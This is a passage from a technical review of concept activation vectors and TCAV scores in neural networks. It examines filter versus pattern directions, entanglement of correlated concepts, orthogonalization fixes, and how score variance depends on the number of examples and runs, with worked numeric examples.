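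The gains were smaller for artifacts that occur naturally in ISIC 2019. In VGG16, accuracy on images with an added ruler rose from 0.72 to 0.79 with the difference of means and to 0.74 with the SVM vector. For skin markings, accuracy stayed at 0.75 with every method. In EfficientNet-B0, correcting for band-aids with the difference of means lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.79 on images with band-aids and from 0.87 to 0.84 on clean ones. For these tests, an automatic procedure cut the artifacts out of some photographs and pasted them into others. Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure makes mistakes.

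In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender choose pattern-CAVs for their correction methods because of these results. One of the methods they test, Projective ClArC, removes the component of every activation along the artifact's vector and replaces it with a constant. If we ignore the constant, projecting out the filter in the two-unit example turns $(s + e, e)$ into $(s/2 + e, s/2 + e)$, so half of the stripe signal remains. Projecting out the pattern gives $(0, e)$, which removes the stripes but also the brightness in the first unit. Delzer and Bender warn about this side effect, noting that the projection also alters images without the artifact and preserves useful features only if they are roughly perpendicular to the artifact's direction.

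Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide further support in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They used similar penalties to make a network rely on the bird rather than the background in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background tends to match the species. The difference of means worked better than the classifiers they tried. They estimated it from pairs of images showing the same bird on land and on water, so little besides the background could affect the vector. They restrict its use to cases where other differences are controlled in this way and the concept shifts activations in a fixed direction.

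### Detecting a concept and changing it

The filter is still the better choice for detecting stripes in a photograph. Pahde and colleagues give the example of concept bottleneck models, which convert activations into concept readings and predict the class from them. These models need accurate readings, and their final classifier can compensate for vectors that don't follow the concepts' true directions.

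Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*, argue that every concept needs both vectors. They call the filter a decoding direction, which locates the concept in an image, and the pattern an encoding direction, which is the right one to follow when testing how the prediction responds to the concept. An analyst with a good filter can recover the pattern from it. If $z = w \cdot a$ is the filter's output, then

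$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{Cov}(a, z)}{\text{Var}(z)}$$

In the two-unit example, $z$ equals $s$, and the formula returns (1, 0). If the filter still lets some brightness through, the estimate includes some of the brightness direction.

With both vectors, the analyst can also calculate how much a concept contributed to a single prediction. A photograph with $s = 2$ and $e = 3$ has activations (5, 3), and the gradient (0.2, 1) gives it a class score of 4. The filter measures 5 − 3 = 2 units of stripes, and the gradient along the pattern is 0.2, so each unit adds 0.2 to the score. Stripes therefore contributed 0.4 and brightness the other 3.6. Doumanoglou and colleagues compute such products for each patch of an image to map where a concept contributes to the prediction. The two vectors also solve the projection problem, because subtracting the filter's output times the pattern turns $(s + e,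 e)$ into $(e, e)$, which removes the stripes and leaves the brightness intact.

The method learns pairs of detectors and encoding directions without concept examples. It groups image patches by the direction of their activations, gives each group a detector, and estimates an encoding direction for each detector. It also guides the search with the network's predictions, which should become uncertain when a patch is changed to make the detectors uncertain. A separate step then names each detector by comparing the regions it marks with labelled images.

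On synthetic data, the method recovered the true pairs. In real vision networks, Doumanoglou and colleagues report that its concepts were often substantially more interpretable than those from principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorization, two standard ways of decomposing activations. However, matching a detector to labelled regions tests only the decoding direction. To check an encoding direction in a real network, an analyst would still have to change the concept in the image and see whether the activations change as predicted.

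## Correlated concepts in one vector

A difference of means ignores brightness only if the striped photographs are, on average, no brighter than the others. If they are brighter, the vector for "striped" points partly towards brightness. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement: a vector labelled with one concept also responds to another. By their definition, a concept's vector $v_1$ is entangled with a second concept if

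$$a^+ \cdot v_1 > a^- \cdot v_1$$

for every activation $a^+$ from an image with the second concept and every activation $a^-$ from an image without it. Real photographs rarely separate that cleanly, so researchers usually treat entanglement as a matter of degree and measure it by the cosine similarity between the two concepts' vectors.

### How co-occurrence changes a vector

Suppose a network represents "red" and "triangle" in perpendicular directions $e_{\text{red}}$ and $e_{\text{triangle}}$, both of length one. An analyst collects red examples that all happen to be triangles, while triangles make up 25% of the negative examples. The two means are $e_{\text{red}} + e_{\text{triangle}}$ and $0.25\,e_{\text{triangle}}$, so the vector for "red" is

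$$v_{\text{red}} = e_{\text{red}} + 0.75\,e_{\text{triangle}}$$

Its length is 1.25, and its cosine with the triangle direction is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6.

If a class score depends only on triangles, its gradient is $e_{\text{triangle}}$. The sensitivity score for "red" is then 0.75 on every image, and the TCAV score is 1, the same as for "triangle". A much weaker correlation would also give a TCAV score of 1, because the TCAV score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity score. For example, if triangles made up 30% of the red examples and 25% of the others, the sensitivity score would be 0.05, which is still positive. Collecting more photographs with the same imbalance would only make this false result more consistent.

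With more concepts, and if their effects on the activations add up, the difference of means for concept $c$ is

$$v_c = \sum_j \big[P(j \mid c) - P(j \mid \text{not } c)\big]\, e_j$$

where $P(j \mid c)$ is the share of the concept examples that also show concept $j$. Concepts that co-occur with $c$ get positive coefficients, and concepts that exclude it get negative ones, which is enough to explain the negative similarities between colours in Elements. Nicolson and colleagues attribute those similarities to the network, but not to a shortage of neurons, because it has more neurons than there are features.

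### Red triangles in Elements

Nicolson and colleagues built Elements so that they could control which properties occur together. Each image contains four objects, and each object has a colour, a shape and a texture. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", and an image can belong to several of them. To study entanglement, they used three colours, four shapes and three textures, and trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions of the dataset:

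| Version | Rule | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Every combination is equally likely | No positive association |
| Red only on triangles | Red objects are always triangles, but triangles can have any colour | Small and positive |
| Always together | Red objects are always triangles, and triangles are always red | Close to that of two vectors for the same concept |

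They also checked the definition directly by taking dot products between the vectors and new images. In the independent version, images of triangles gave about the same values on the "red" vector as random images did. In the other two versions, the triangle images gave higher values.

The TCAV scores changed too. In the independent version, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". When red occurred only on triangles, "red" also had a high score, although colour isn't part of the class rule.

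Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of them correctly. Triangles in this version can also be green or blue, so a network that needed red would have missed some of them. They conclude that the network probably doesn't use red and that the score comes from the association between the two vectors.

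The perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red, but the network could still use it as extra evidence. In this version, a striped red object is always a striped triangle, so a network that raised the class score for red would make no mistakes on such images. A TCAV score is supposed to detect this kind of influence, even if the influence never changes a classification. Recolouring a striped green triangle red and comparing the two class scores would be a more direct test of whether the network uses red.

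### Correlations that exist only in the audit

The concept examples in Elements came from the same version of the dataset as the network's training images, so the correlation changed in both at once. Rane and colleagues changed it only in the audit images. They took the skin-lesion network trained on images without the artificial microscope lens and audited it repeatedly, with the lens appearing on more of the melanomas each time. The correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94 across the audits.

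The linear probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, reaching 12% of the total importance of 18 artifacts and classes, compared with an equal share of 5.6%. CAV scores for the lens stayed high and fluctuated, whether the vectors were classifier weights or patterns. An unfamiliar lens may affect a prediction by accident, for example by hiding part of the lesion, so its true influence might not be exactly zero. But a feature's influence on a fixed network can't depend on how often an auditor pairs it with melanoma.

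Rane and colleagues then tested a timestamp that no network had seen in training, using a network that did rely on the lens. As the correlation between timestamp and lens rose from 0.32 to 0.95, the timestamp's share stayed near 9% with patterns but varied between 0.5% and 11% across audit sets with classifier weights.

An analyst can introduce such correlations without noticing. In a network trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues found that the vector for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the concept examples show a hedge beside a path or road, which makes the similarity to "hedge" less surprising. Shared negative examples can also make vectors similar, as with the regular and irregular blood vessels, so an analyst can't tell from a high cosine similarity alone why two vectors are similar.

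### Pushing the vectors apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, correct the vectors after training and leave the network unchanged. They compute a pattern for every concept and then adjust all the patterns together by gradient descent on the loss

$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2$$

The first term measures how well each concept's label and vector account for the activations, so it keeps the vectors near their starting directions. In the second term, the rows of $C$ are the vectors scaled to length one, so the entries of $CC^\top$ are their cosine similarities. Subtracting the identity matrix $I$ removes the ones on the diagonal. The penalty sums the squares of the other entries, so it is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.6 contribute 0.36 twice, or 0.72.

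The weight $\alpha$ controls how strongly the method pushes the vectors to be perpendicular. At zero the vectors don't change, and at very large values the method would probably return perpendicular directions that have little to do with the concepts. To avoid this, Erogullari and colleagues monitor each vector's AUC for detecting its concept and suggest stopping when the AUC falls too far. An analyst can also give chosen pairs of concepts a larger or smaller penalty.

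Tests of the method used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, and synthetic birds from FunnyBirds. In CelebA, attributes such as "mustache" and "necktie" co-occur because both are more common in men. In the bird images, a correlation was created by giving 70% of the birds with a certain beak the same type of tail. The tests used the last convolutional layers of a VGG16 and a ResNet18.

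After 300 passes through the data, the vectors were perpendicular or nearly so in every experiment. The average AUC usually rose at first, then fell and settled slightly below its starting value. In a separate test with random starting vectors, values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 gave perpendicular vectors without this loss, while much larger values drastically reduced the AUC.

The averages hide differences between concepts. In the VGG16 trained on CelebA, "Pale Skin" gained the most AUC and "Young" lost the most, while "Black Hair" barely changed. The lower AUC doesn't necessarily mean that the vector for "Young" got worse. Correlated features help to detect a concept, so a vector that no longer responds to grey hair may be less accurate at picking out young people but closer to what an analyst means by youth. Erogullari and colleagues call the AUC a proxy for the correctness of a direction,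 but it's a weak one because a filter can detect a concept perfectly and still point in the wrong direction.

Their tests of the vectors' effects are more informative. They added the "necktie" vector to the encoding of a face in a generative model. In the examples they show, the original vector added a mustache or eyeglasses along with the tie, while the corrected vector added only the tie.

In another test, the researchers put timestamps on 40% of the CelebA photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a hair-colour classifier would learn to rely on the timestamps. A white box appeared on half of the images with a timestamp and on 10% of those without. They then used Projective ClArC to remove the timestamp's vector from the activations. With the original vector, accuracy improved slightly on images with timestamps but dropped a lot on clean images. With the corrected vector,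 the classifier did well on both.

The timestamp's correlation with hair colour probably explains much of the damage. Timestamps are 80 times as common in photographs of blond people as in others. Even if only a tenth of the photographs showed blond hair, they would have about 90% of the timestamps. The original vector must therefore contain much of the "blond" direction, which the classifier needs. The corrected vector could avoid that direction because "Blond Hair" was one of the labelled concepts in the penalty, but the method can't protect a feature that nobody has labelled.

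### Concepts that should have similar vectors

Some vectors are similar because their concepts really are related. CelebA has labels for "Goatee" and "No Beard", and giving someone a goatee necessarily changes the second label. Smiling, raised cheekbones and a slightly open mouth also go together, partly because a smile causes the other two. Perpendicular vectors for such concepts would describe changes that don't happen to real faces. The penalty treats these pairs the same way as neckties and mustaches unless the analyst reduces the weights for these pairs, which requires knowing beforehand which relations are real.

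Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, start from the opposite concern, that vectors may fail to reflect known relations between concepts. They compare each concept's nearest neighbours among the vectors with the concepts it co-occurs with in the data. In a set of handwritten digits where each digit has its own colour, the CAV for every digit was closest to the CAV for its colour. This was an easy test because a digit and its colour label the same images, so both vectors come from the same examples.

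The results were worse where concepts were only partly related. For 112 attributes of birds, the nearest neighbours of a CAV often changed between training runs or after small changes to the images and labels, so a table of cosine similarities from a single run is a poor check for entanglement. Raman and colleagues simulated an expert who supplies the true values of some attributes, and estimated the others from the attributes with the most similar vectors. The bird classifier became more accurate when similarity was based on how often attributes co-occur, but up to 10% less accurate when it was based on CAVs.

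If the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were nearly the same in the version of Elements where the two always occur together, Raman and colleagues would count that as a success, but Nicolson and colleagues consider it the clearest case of entanglement. Which view is right depends on what the vectors are for. An analyst can use the way wing and tail colours co-occur to guess a bird's tail colour from its wing colour, but needs a vector that changes only the tail colour to find out whether the network uses it.

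### Perpendicular vectors can still be wrong

Making two vectors perpendicular doesn't guarantee that either points in the direction of its concept. In the version of Elements with red only on triangles, suppose a third of the triangles are red. With the red component first, the difference of means is (1, 0.75) for "red" and (1/3, 1) for "triangle". Their cosine is 0.82, although the true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular.

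*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses Löwdin orthogonalization, which replaces a set of vectors with the closest perpendicular set, because "baldness" and "male" can have similar vectors in models that link images and text. With two vectors of equal length, it turns both by the same angle. *Probing the Probes* suggests the Gram–Schmidt process to remove spurious components. This keeps one vector fixed and subtracts its direction from the other. Here is what each does to the "red" vector, with its sensitivity score for a class that depends only on triangles:

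| Method | Vector for "red" | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0.75) | 0.75 |
| Löwdin orthogonalization | (0.99, 0.16) | 0.16 |
| Gram–Schmidt, with "triangle" fixed | (0.675, −0.225) | −0.225 |
| Difference of means, with triangles of other colours as negative examples | (1, 0) | 0 |

Löwdin orthogonalization brings the vector much closer to the true direction, but the TCAV score is still 1. Gram–Schmidt flips the score to 0, because the "triangle" vector contains some red and subtracting it removes too much. If the analyst kept "red" fixed instead, its vector wouldn't change. So the explanation depends on the order in which the analyst processes the concepts. It also depends on which concepts the analyst includes, since each new one can rotate the vectors again.

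*Probing the Probes* cautions that fully optimizing for orthogonality may be impractical in high dimensions, where the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially. So orthogonality is weak evidence that a vector represents the intended concept.

Comparing red triangles with green and blue triangles, as in the last row of the table, solves the problem because the shape cancels out. Another solution is to regress the activations on the "red" and "triangle" labels together, which estimates the effect of each with the other held constant. In this example, the regression also gives (1, 0) for red.

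Neither approach works if red and triangle always occur together, because the two labels are then identical and there are no green triangles to use as negative examples. The activations change only by $e_{\text{red}} + e_{\text{triangle}}$, and every way of dividing that sum between the two concepts fits the data equally well. An orthogonality penalty could still produce two perpendicular vectors with perfect AUCs, but the vector labeled "red" could just as easily be the triangle direction. To separate the concepts, an analyst needs new images, such as red squares. Even then, a network that never saw a red square in training may not distinguish the two concepts, because training did not require it to.

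ICON, the method Rane and colleagues propose, also considers all the concepts together. When concepts share variance in the activations, it assigns the shared part to the strongest contributor. In simulated brain images with known answers, raising the correlation of irrelevant concepts from 0 to 0.6 increased their apparent importance 8 to 12 times with a linear probe, but at most 1.2 times with ICON. ICON's estimates were still far from exact. On a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement), its error in the layer before the output was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best other method. Its rule for shared variance can also give too little credit to the weaker of two correlated concepts when the network uses both.

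### Removing distractors or correlated concepts

A filter can exclude a correlated concept that a pattern includes. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a short argument for why. If a linear classifier's output for "red" doesn't depend on shape, its weight vector must be perpendicular to every activation change that comes from shape alone. In the red-triangle example without noise, the filter for "red" is (1, 0), which is correct, while the pattern keeps the full 0.75 of triangle.

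With noise, the filter removes only part of the triangle. If each unit has independent noise with a variance of 0.1 and the two sets are the same size, least squares gives a vector proportional to (1, 0.39), because triangles still help identify red objects when the red signal is unclear. The cosine with the triangle direction falls from 0.6 to 0.36, but the TCAV score for the triangle class is still 1. This may be why Nicolson and colleagues, who used linear classifiers, found little similarity between the vectors but a high score for "red".

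The filter is also correct in the noise-free case only because the two concept directions are perpendicular. The paper on compositional generalization argues that models need such directions if they are to handle new combinations of concepts, but a network trained on a few combinations may not have them. In the earlier example, stripes move the activations along (1, 0), brightness moves them along (1, 1), and the class score has the gradient (0.2, 1). If striped photographs also differ in brightness, the two vectors give these sensitivity scores, where 0.2 is correct:

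| Average brightness of striped photographs | Pattern | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Higher by 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Lower by 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The filter is wrong in every row. The pattern is right when brightness is an independent distractor, but if brightness is correlated with stripes in the examples, the pattern can be too high or have the wrong sign. Switching from a classifier to the difference of means therefore removes the error caused by an independent distractor but can worsen the error caused by correlation. Balancing the examples for brightness before taking the difference of means avoids both errors, provided the analyst knows that brightness matters and has enough dark striped photographs.

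Erogullari and colleagues used patterns as their baseline, so their vectors started with all of the correlation in the data. They didn't compare the corrected patterns with classifier weights, which might have been less entangled even without correction.

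## Why repeated runs give different scores

Even when the concept examples, layer and fitting method stay the same, a TCAV score can be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, because each run draws new negative examples. For this reason, Kim and colleagues average over many runs. Wenkmann and Garreau ask how many runs are enough, how many negative examples each run needs, and what limits the stability of the result.

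### Three quantities that vary

The vector, the sensitivity scores and the TCAV score all change between runs, but by different amounts. Wenkmann and Garreau measure the vector's variability by summing the variances of its entries. An image's sensitivity score depends only on the part of the vector that lies along that image's gradient $z$, so the score's variance is $z^\top \Sigma z$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vector across runs.

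Suppose a layer has two units, and the CAV averages (2, 0) over many runs. Its two entries vary independently, with a variance of 0.01 in the first and 1 in the second. Two zebra photographs then give these results:

| Zebra image | Gradient | Mean sensitivity | Standard deviation | Runs with a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.05 | All |
| B | (0.02, 0.5) | 0.04 | 0.5 | 53% |

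Nearly all of the vector's variance is in the second entry, which doesn't affect image A's sensitivity. Image B's sensitivity is close to zero and its gradient points along the noisy entry, so the sensitivity is nearly as likely to be negative as positive. If these were the only two zebras, the TCAV score would be 1 in about half of the runs and 0.5 in the rest. Using four times as many negative examples would halve both standard deviations, but image B's sensitivity would still be positive in only 56% of runs.

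### How fast the vector settles

For a difference of means with fixed concept examples, the vector's variance is exactly proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of negative examples. Wenkmann and Garreau prove a similar result for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. As $N$ grows, the vector $v_N$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_\infty)$$

so its deviations from a limiting vector $v_\infty$ follow a normal distribution with a covariance of about $\Sigma_\infty/N$. Ten times as many negative examples give a tenth of the variance. The proof makes four assumptions:

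- The random images surround the mean of the concept examples. This fails if, in some direction, no random image lies beyond that mean.
- The classifier's offset falls as random images come to outnumber concept examples, at a rate that keeps the problem well behaved.
- The vector converges to some limit.
- Extreme activations are rare enough. Any layer with bounded activations meets this condition.

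Because of the third assumption, the theorem establishes only how and how quickly the vector converges, not whether it does. Each sensitivity score is a dot product of the vector with a fixed gradient, so the scores have the same $1/N$ rate.

The equations in the proof also reveal what the limiting vector is. If there are $M$ concept examples with mean activation $\bar{a}_c$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, then

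$$v_\infty = \frac{M}{\lambda}\,(\bar{a}_c - \tilde{a}_n), \qquad \tilde{a}_n = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{v_\infty \cdot a}\,a]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{v_\infty \cdot a}]}$$

where the expectations run over random images. With enough negative examples, logistic regression therefore gives a kind of difference of means in which the random images that most resemble the concept count most. Those may be a small share of the sample, which could explain why logistic regression needs more negative examples to settle than the plain difference of means.

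Wenkmann and Garreau also prove $1/N$ results for SVMs and concept activation regions, but their SVM result averages the loss over all images. The concept examples' share of the loss therefore approaches zero as the number of random images, $N$, grows, and the limiting vector does not depend on the concept examples. An analyst who trains an SVM on 50 photographs of stripes and 50,000 random ones should give the two sets equal total weight, as the proof for concept activation regions does.

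### The experiments

To test the theory, Wenkmann and Garreau varied $N$ from 10 to 300. At each value they trained 50 vectors on separate random draws and measured how much the vectors differed, and they repeated the whole procedure ten times. The experiments covered four kinds of data:

- **Images:** the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in ResNet-50 and other classifiers.
- **Tables:** "male" and "female" in a small network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000.
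- **Text:** positive, negative and neutral adjectives in a BERT classifier of film reviews and in SmolLM2, a small language model.
- **Images with text:** the three image concepts in CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a caption, and in LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures.

They conclude that the vector's variance falls roughly as $1/N$ in all of these settings. The curves they fitted to the results show large differences between methods, however. Each curve has the form $a/N + b$, where $b$ is the part of the variance that more negative examples don't reduce. Going from 10 to 300 examples would divide the variance by 30 if $b$ were zero. For one layer each of ResNet-50 and BERT, the fitted curves give:

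| Network and method | Vector variance divided by | TCAV score variance divided by | Standard deviation of the TCAV score at $N = 300$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, logistic regression | 6.9 | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, SVM | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, difference of means | 21 | 9.8 | 0.02 |
| BERT, logistic regression | 4.8 | 2.3 | 0.15 |
| BERT, SVM | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.19 |
| BERT, difference of means | 30 | 30 | 0.04 |

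Only the difference of means comes close to the $1/N$ rate in this range. The SVM gains little from thirty times as many negative examples. The variance may still fall towards zero beyond 300, since a slow decline is hard to distinguish from a floor over a short range. But an analyst with a few hundred random photographs can't assume the variance will fall at the theoretical rate.

In further tests on the census data, a stronger penalty during fitting made the vectors more stable, and rescaling the activations changed how much the sensitivity scores varied. The random starting point of the classifier's training had little effect, so most of the variability in that setting came from the choice of negative examples.

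### Why the TCAV score can stay unstable

In many of the experiments, the TCAV score's variance fell at first and then levelled off, even while the vector kept improving. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity scores are at or near zero and easily change sign. Because all the inputs share one vector, many of these scores can change sign together, so their errors don't cancel out.

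The fitted curves suggest that borderline inputs are only part of the explanation. The score's variance levels off most where the vector's variance also levels off, as with the SVM. Neither variance levels off for the difference of means in BERT. Some of the plateau in the score's variance may therefore come from vectors that are still unstable at $N = 300$.

An input also has to be exactly neutral to keep changing sign forever. *α-TCAV* describes this with a simple model of one image. Over repeated draws of the examples, the sensitivity score $S$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ now counts all the examples used for the vector. Each run casts a vote for the image: 1 if $S$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The probability of a positive vote is

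$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the variance of the vote is $p(1-p)$.

Suppose the concept has a weak positive effect, with $\mu = 0.04\sigma$. With 100 examples, the expected vote is $\Phi(0.4) = 0.66$ and the variance is 0.23. With 10,000 examples, the expected vote is $\Phi(4)$, nearly 1, and the variance is nearly 0. If the concept is neutral ($\mu = 0$), the expected vote is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, the maximum for any score between 0 and 1, however many examples are used.

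When an image is nearly neutral to a concept, the sign of its sensitivity does stabilize as the analyst collects more concept examples, but slowly. An image with half the mean sensitivity needs four times as many examples to reach the same certainty. Permanent instability is most likely in a layer followed only by linear steps, because every image of a class has the same gradient there. A neutral concept's TCAV score in such a layer would jump between 0 and 1 however many examples the analyst collected.

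### What averaging over runs changes

Averaging scores over several runs reduces the variance even when adding examples to each run doesn't. If $s$ runs are independent and each score has variance $\sigma_T^2$, the average score has variance $\sigma_T^2/s$. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed the trend by dividing 2,000 random images into separate sets, training a vector on each and averaging the TCAV scores. The average became more stable as they divided the images into more sets.

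Dividing a fixed number of examples between runs also makes each vector noisier. In the model, splitting 100 examples into five runs of 20 lowers the variance of the vote from 0.23 to 0.05, but the expected vote falls from 0.66 to 0.57. The score becomes more stable partly because it moves towards 0.5, where it is less informative about the concept.

Adding more runs of the same size doesn't correct this. Five hundred runs of 20 examples would give an average very close to 0.57, although the true effect is positive and a perfect vector would give a vote of 1. With 100 examples per run the average would approach 0.66, and with 2,500 it would approach 0.98. Two analysts who study the same network can therefore report different scores just because they used different numbers of examples per run. To interpret a score, readers need to know the number of examples per run as well as the number of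 runs (typically 500 for Kim and colleagues, and 30 for Nicolson and colleagues).

Splitting a fixed set of examples across several runs can even increase the variance. With 2,500 examples and the same weak effect, one run has a variance of 0.022, while the average of five runs of 500 has a variance of 0.030. A single vector trained on all 2,500 would get the sign right 98% of the time, so splitting mostly adds noise. The $1/s$ rule holds when each run uses new examples, but it isn't reliable when the runs divide a fixed number of them.

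### Replacing the hard vote with a smooth one

*α-TCAV* proposes to train one vector on the whole budget and change how each image votes. Instead of 0 or 1, the image contributes

$$\Phi(\alpha S)$$

A sensitivity score far above zero still counts as almost 1, and one far below zero as almost 0, but a score near zero counts as about 0.5. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how sharply the count rises from 0 to 1. A very large $\alpha$ reproduces the ordinary TCAV vote, and an $\alpha$ near zero gives 0.5 for every image.

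The paper derives two settings. The calibrated setting, $\alpha^\dagger = \sqrt{N}/\sigma$, makes the vote equal to the probability that the true sensitivity $\mu$ is positive, given the observed score. This calculation assumes that all values of $\mu$ were equally plausible beforehand. The matched setting,

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-1}}$$

gives the same expected vote as averaging $s$ runs on separate parts of the budget. Its variance is never larger than that of the average, and it is about a third smaller when the concept is neutral. The reason is that an average of five runs depends on which examples happened to land in which run. Under the model, the matched vote equals the expected result over all the ways the five vectors could have varied around their common average, so it removes that source of chance without training the five vectors.

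For the weak effect of $\mu = 0.04\sigma$, the model's formulas allow a direct comparison. The last two columns give the mean squared distance from 1, the vote that a perfect vector would produce:

| Method | Expected vote, $N = 100$ | Variance, $N = 100$ | Squared error, $N = 100$ | Squared error, $N = 2{,}500$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, hard vote | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Five vectors, average of hard votes | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
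| One vector, matched smooth vote | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| One vector, calibrated smooth vote | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

Always answering 0.5, whatever the data, would give a squared error of 0.25. With 100 examples, a single hard vote does worse than this baseline and the other methods do only slightly better than it, because the vector is too noisy for any voting method to extract much from it. With 2,500 examples, the single hard vote and the calibrated vote are the most accurate, because the other two methods still pull the result towards 0.5.

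In both settings, $\alpha$ grows with the number of examples $N$ and cancels the benefit of the more precise vector, so the vote for a neutral concept doesn't settle at 0.5. The calibrated vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for any $N$, so one neutral image in twenty would get a vote above 0.95. Keeping $\alpha$ fixed as $N$ grows would bring neutral votes to 0.5, but votes for weak real effects would also stay close to 0.5.

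### Calibrating each image

Images in the same class have different gradients, so their sensitivity scores are uncertain by different amounts. A single $\sigma$ estimated from the spread of scores across zebras would mix this uncertainty with real differences between the zebras. *α-TCAV* therefore divides each image's score by its own standard deviation $\tau_i$ and averages the smooth votes over the $m$ images of the class:

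$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right), \qquad \tau_i^2 = z_i^\top \Sigma z_i$$

Setting $\kappa = 1$ gives the calibrated version, and setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ gives the matched version. An image with zero gradient gets a vote of 0.5.

When the concept vector is a difference of means, the analyst can estimate $\tau_i$ without training a second vector. *Concept activation vectors* gives the formula for the vector's variance in matrix form, and the formula also applies along a single gradient. To get $\tau_i^2$, the analyst takes the dot product of each example's activations with the image's gradient, computes the variance within each set, divides it by the size of the set and adds the two results.

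Suppose each set has 50 examples and two zebra photographs both have a sensitivity score of 0.2. For the first photograph, the dot products have variances of 0.3 and 0.2 in the two sets, so $\tau^2 = 0.006 + 0.004 = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.1$. For the second, the variances are 5 and 3, so $\tau = 0.4$. Both photographs get a hard vote of 1, but their calibrated votes are $\Phi(2) = 0.98$ and $\Phi(0.5) = 0.69$. With five runs to match, the calibrated votes would be 0.84 and 0.60.

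The class average is harder to interpret than the results for individual images. A score of 0.7 could mean that stripes almost certainly raise the model's zebra score for 70% of the zebra images and lower it for the rest, or that the evidence is equally weak for every image. And since every result uses the same concept vector, averaging over more images doesn't remove the vector's error. For both reasons, a class average of 0.9 isn't a 90% probability that the class depends on the concept.

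### A test on bird photographs

*α-TCAV* tests these predictions on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with labelled attributes. The experiment used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet with a new classifier on top, and computed each vector as a difference of means. It covered three random seeds for the network, ten attributes and ten bird classes, with budgets of 40, 160 and 400 examples. For each combination, it redrew the examples 250 times and gave every method the same draws. The runs-and-average method split each draw into five equal parts.

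The matched smooth score closely followed the average of five runs and had the lowest variance of the four methods. The ordinary hard score from one vector varied most. The variance of every method's class score fell as the budget grew, though generally more slowly than $1/N$. The fall in the hard score's variance is further evidence that it doesn't have to level off when the vector is a difference of means.

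Smoothing barely changed which concepts ranked as most important. The matched scores ranked the concepts almost exactly as the five-run averages did, and the calibrated scores agreed just as closely with the ordinary ones. An analyst who only wants to rank clearly different concepts would gain little from the new method, which is more useful for deciding how seriously to take a concept with a score close to 0.5.

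### How to spend a budget of examples

For uses that need the vector itself, such as removing a bias from a network, both sides recommend training one vector on all the examples. Wenkmann and Garreau prefer the difference of means for this because it gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing time.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging TCAV scores over several runs, each with a modest number of negative examples. *α-TCAV* instead recommends training one vector on the whole budget of examples and having each image contribute a smooth value to the score. The better choice depends on several assumptions.

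If random photographs are easy to get, the analyst doesn't have to divide a limited supply among runs. Each run can use many negative examples, which keeps the score from shrinking towards 0.5, and additional runs then reduce the variance. The case for a single vector is stronger when examples are limited.

Wenkmann and Garreau analyse runs that all reuse the same concept examples, so the average over those runs leaves out the uncertainty in the concept set. *α-TCAV* instead models averaging by dividing the concept examples and the random examples among the runs. With 50 photographs of stripes and five runs, each vector would be computed from ten photographs, which makes averaging look worse than it does in the usual procedure. The single-vector method can include the uncertainty from the concept set through $\tau_i$ while still using all 50 photographs.

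The guarantees for the smooth vote hold only if the vectors are normally distributed with a known covariance and the small runs have the same average vector as the large one. With a difference of means, the averages match exactly and the vectors are approximately normal. With an SVM, the averages may not match, because the expected direction can change with the number of examples. The SVM's covariance also has no equally simple formula, so the analyst might have to train many SVMs to estimate it, which would cancel most of the computation saved. Averaging over runs doesn't require these conditions and works with any classifier.

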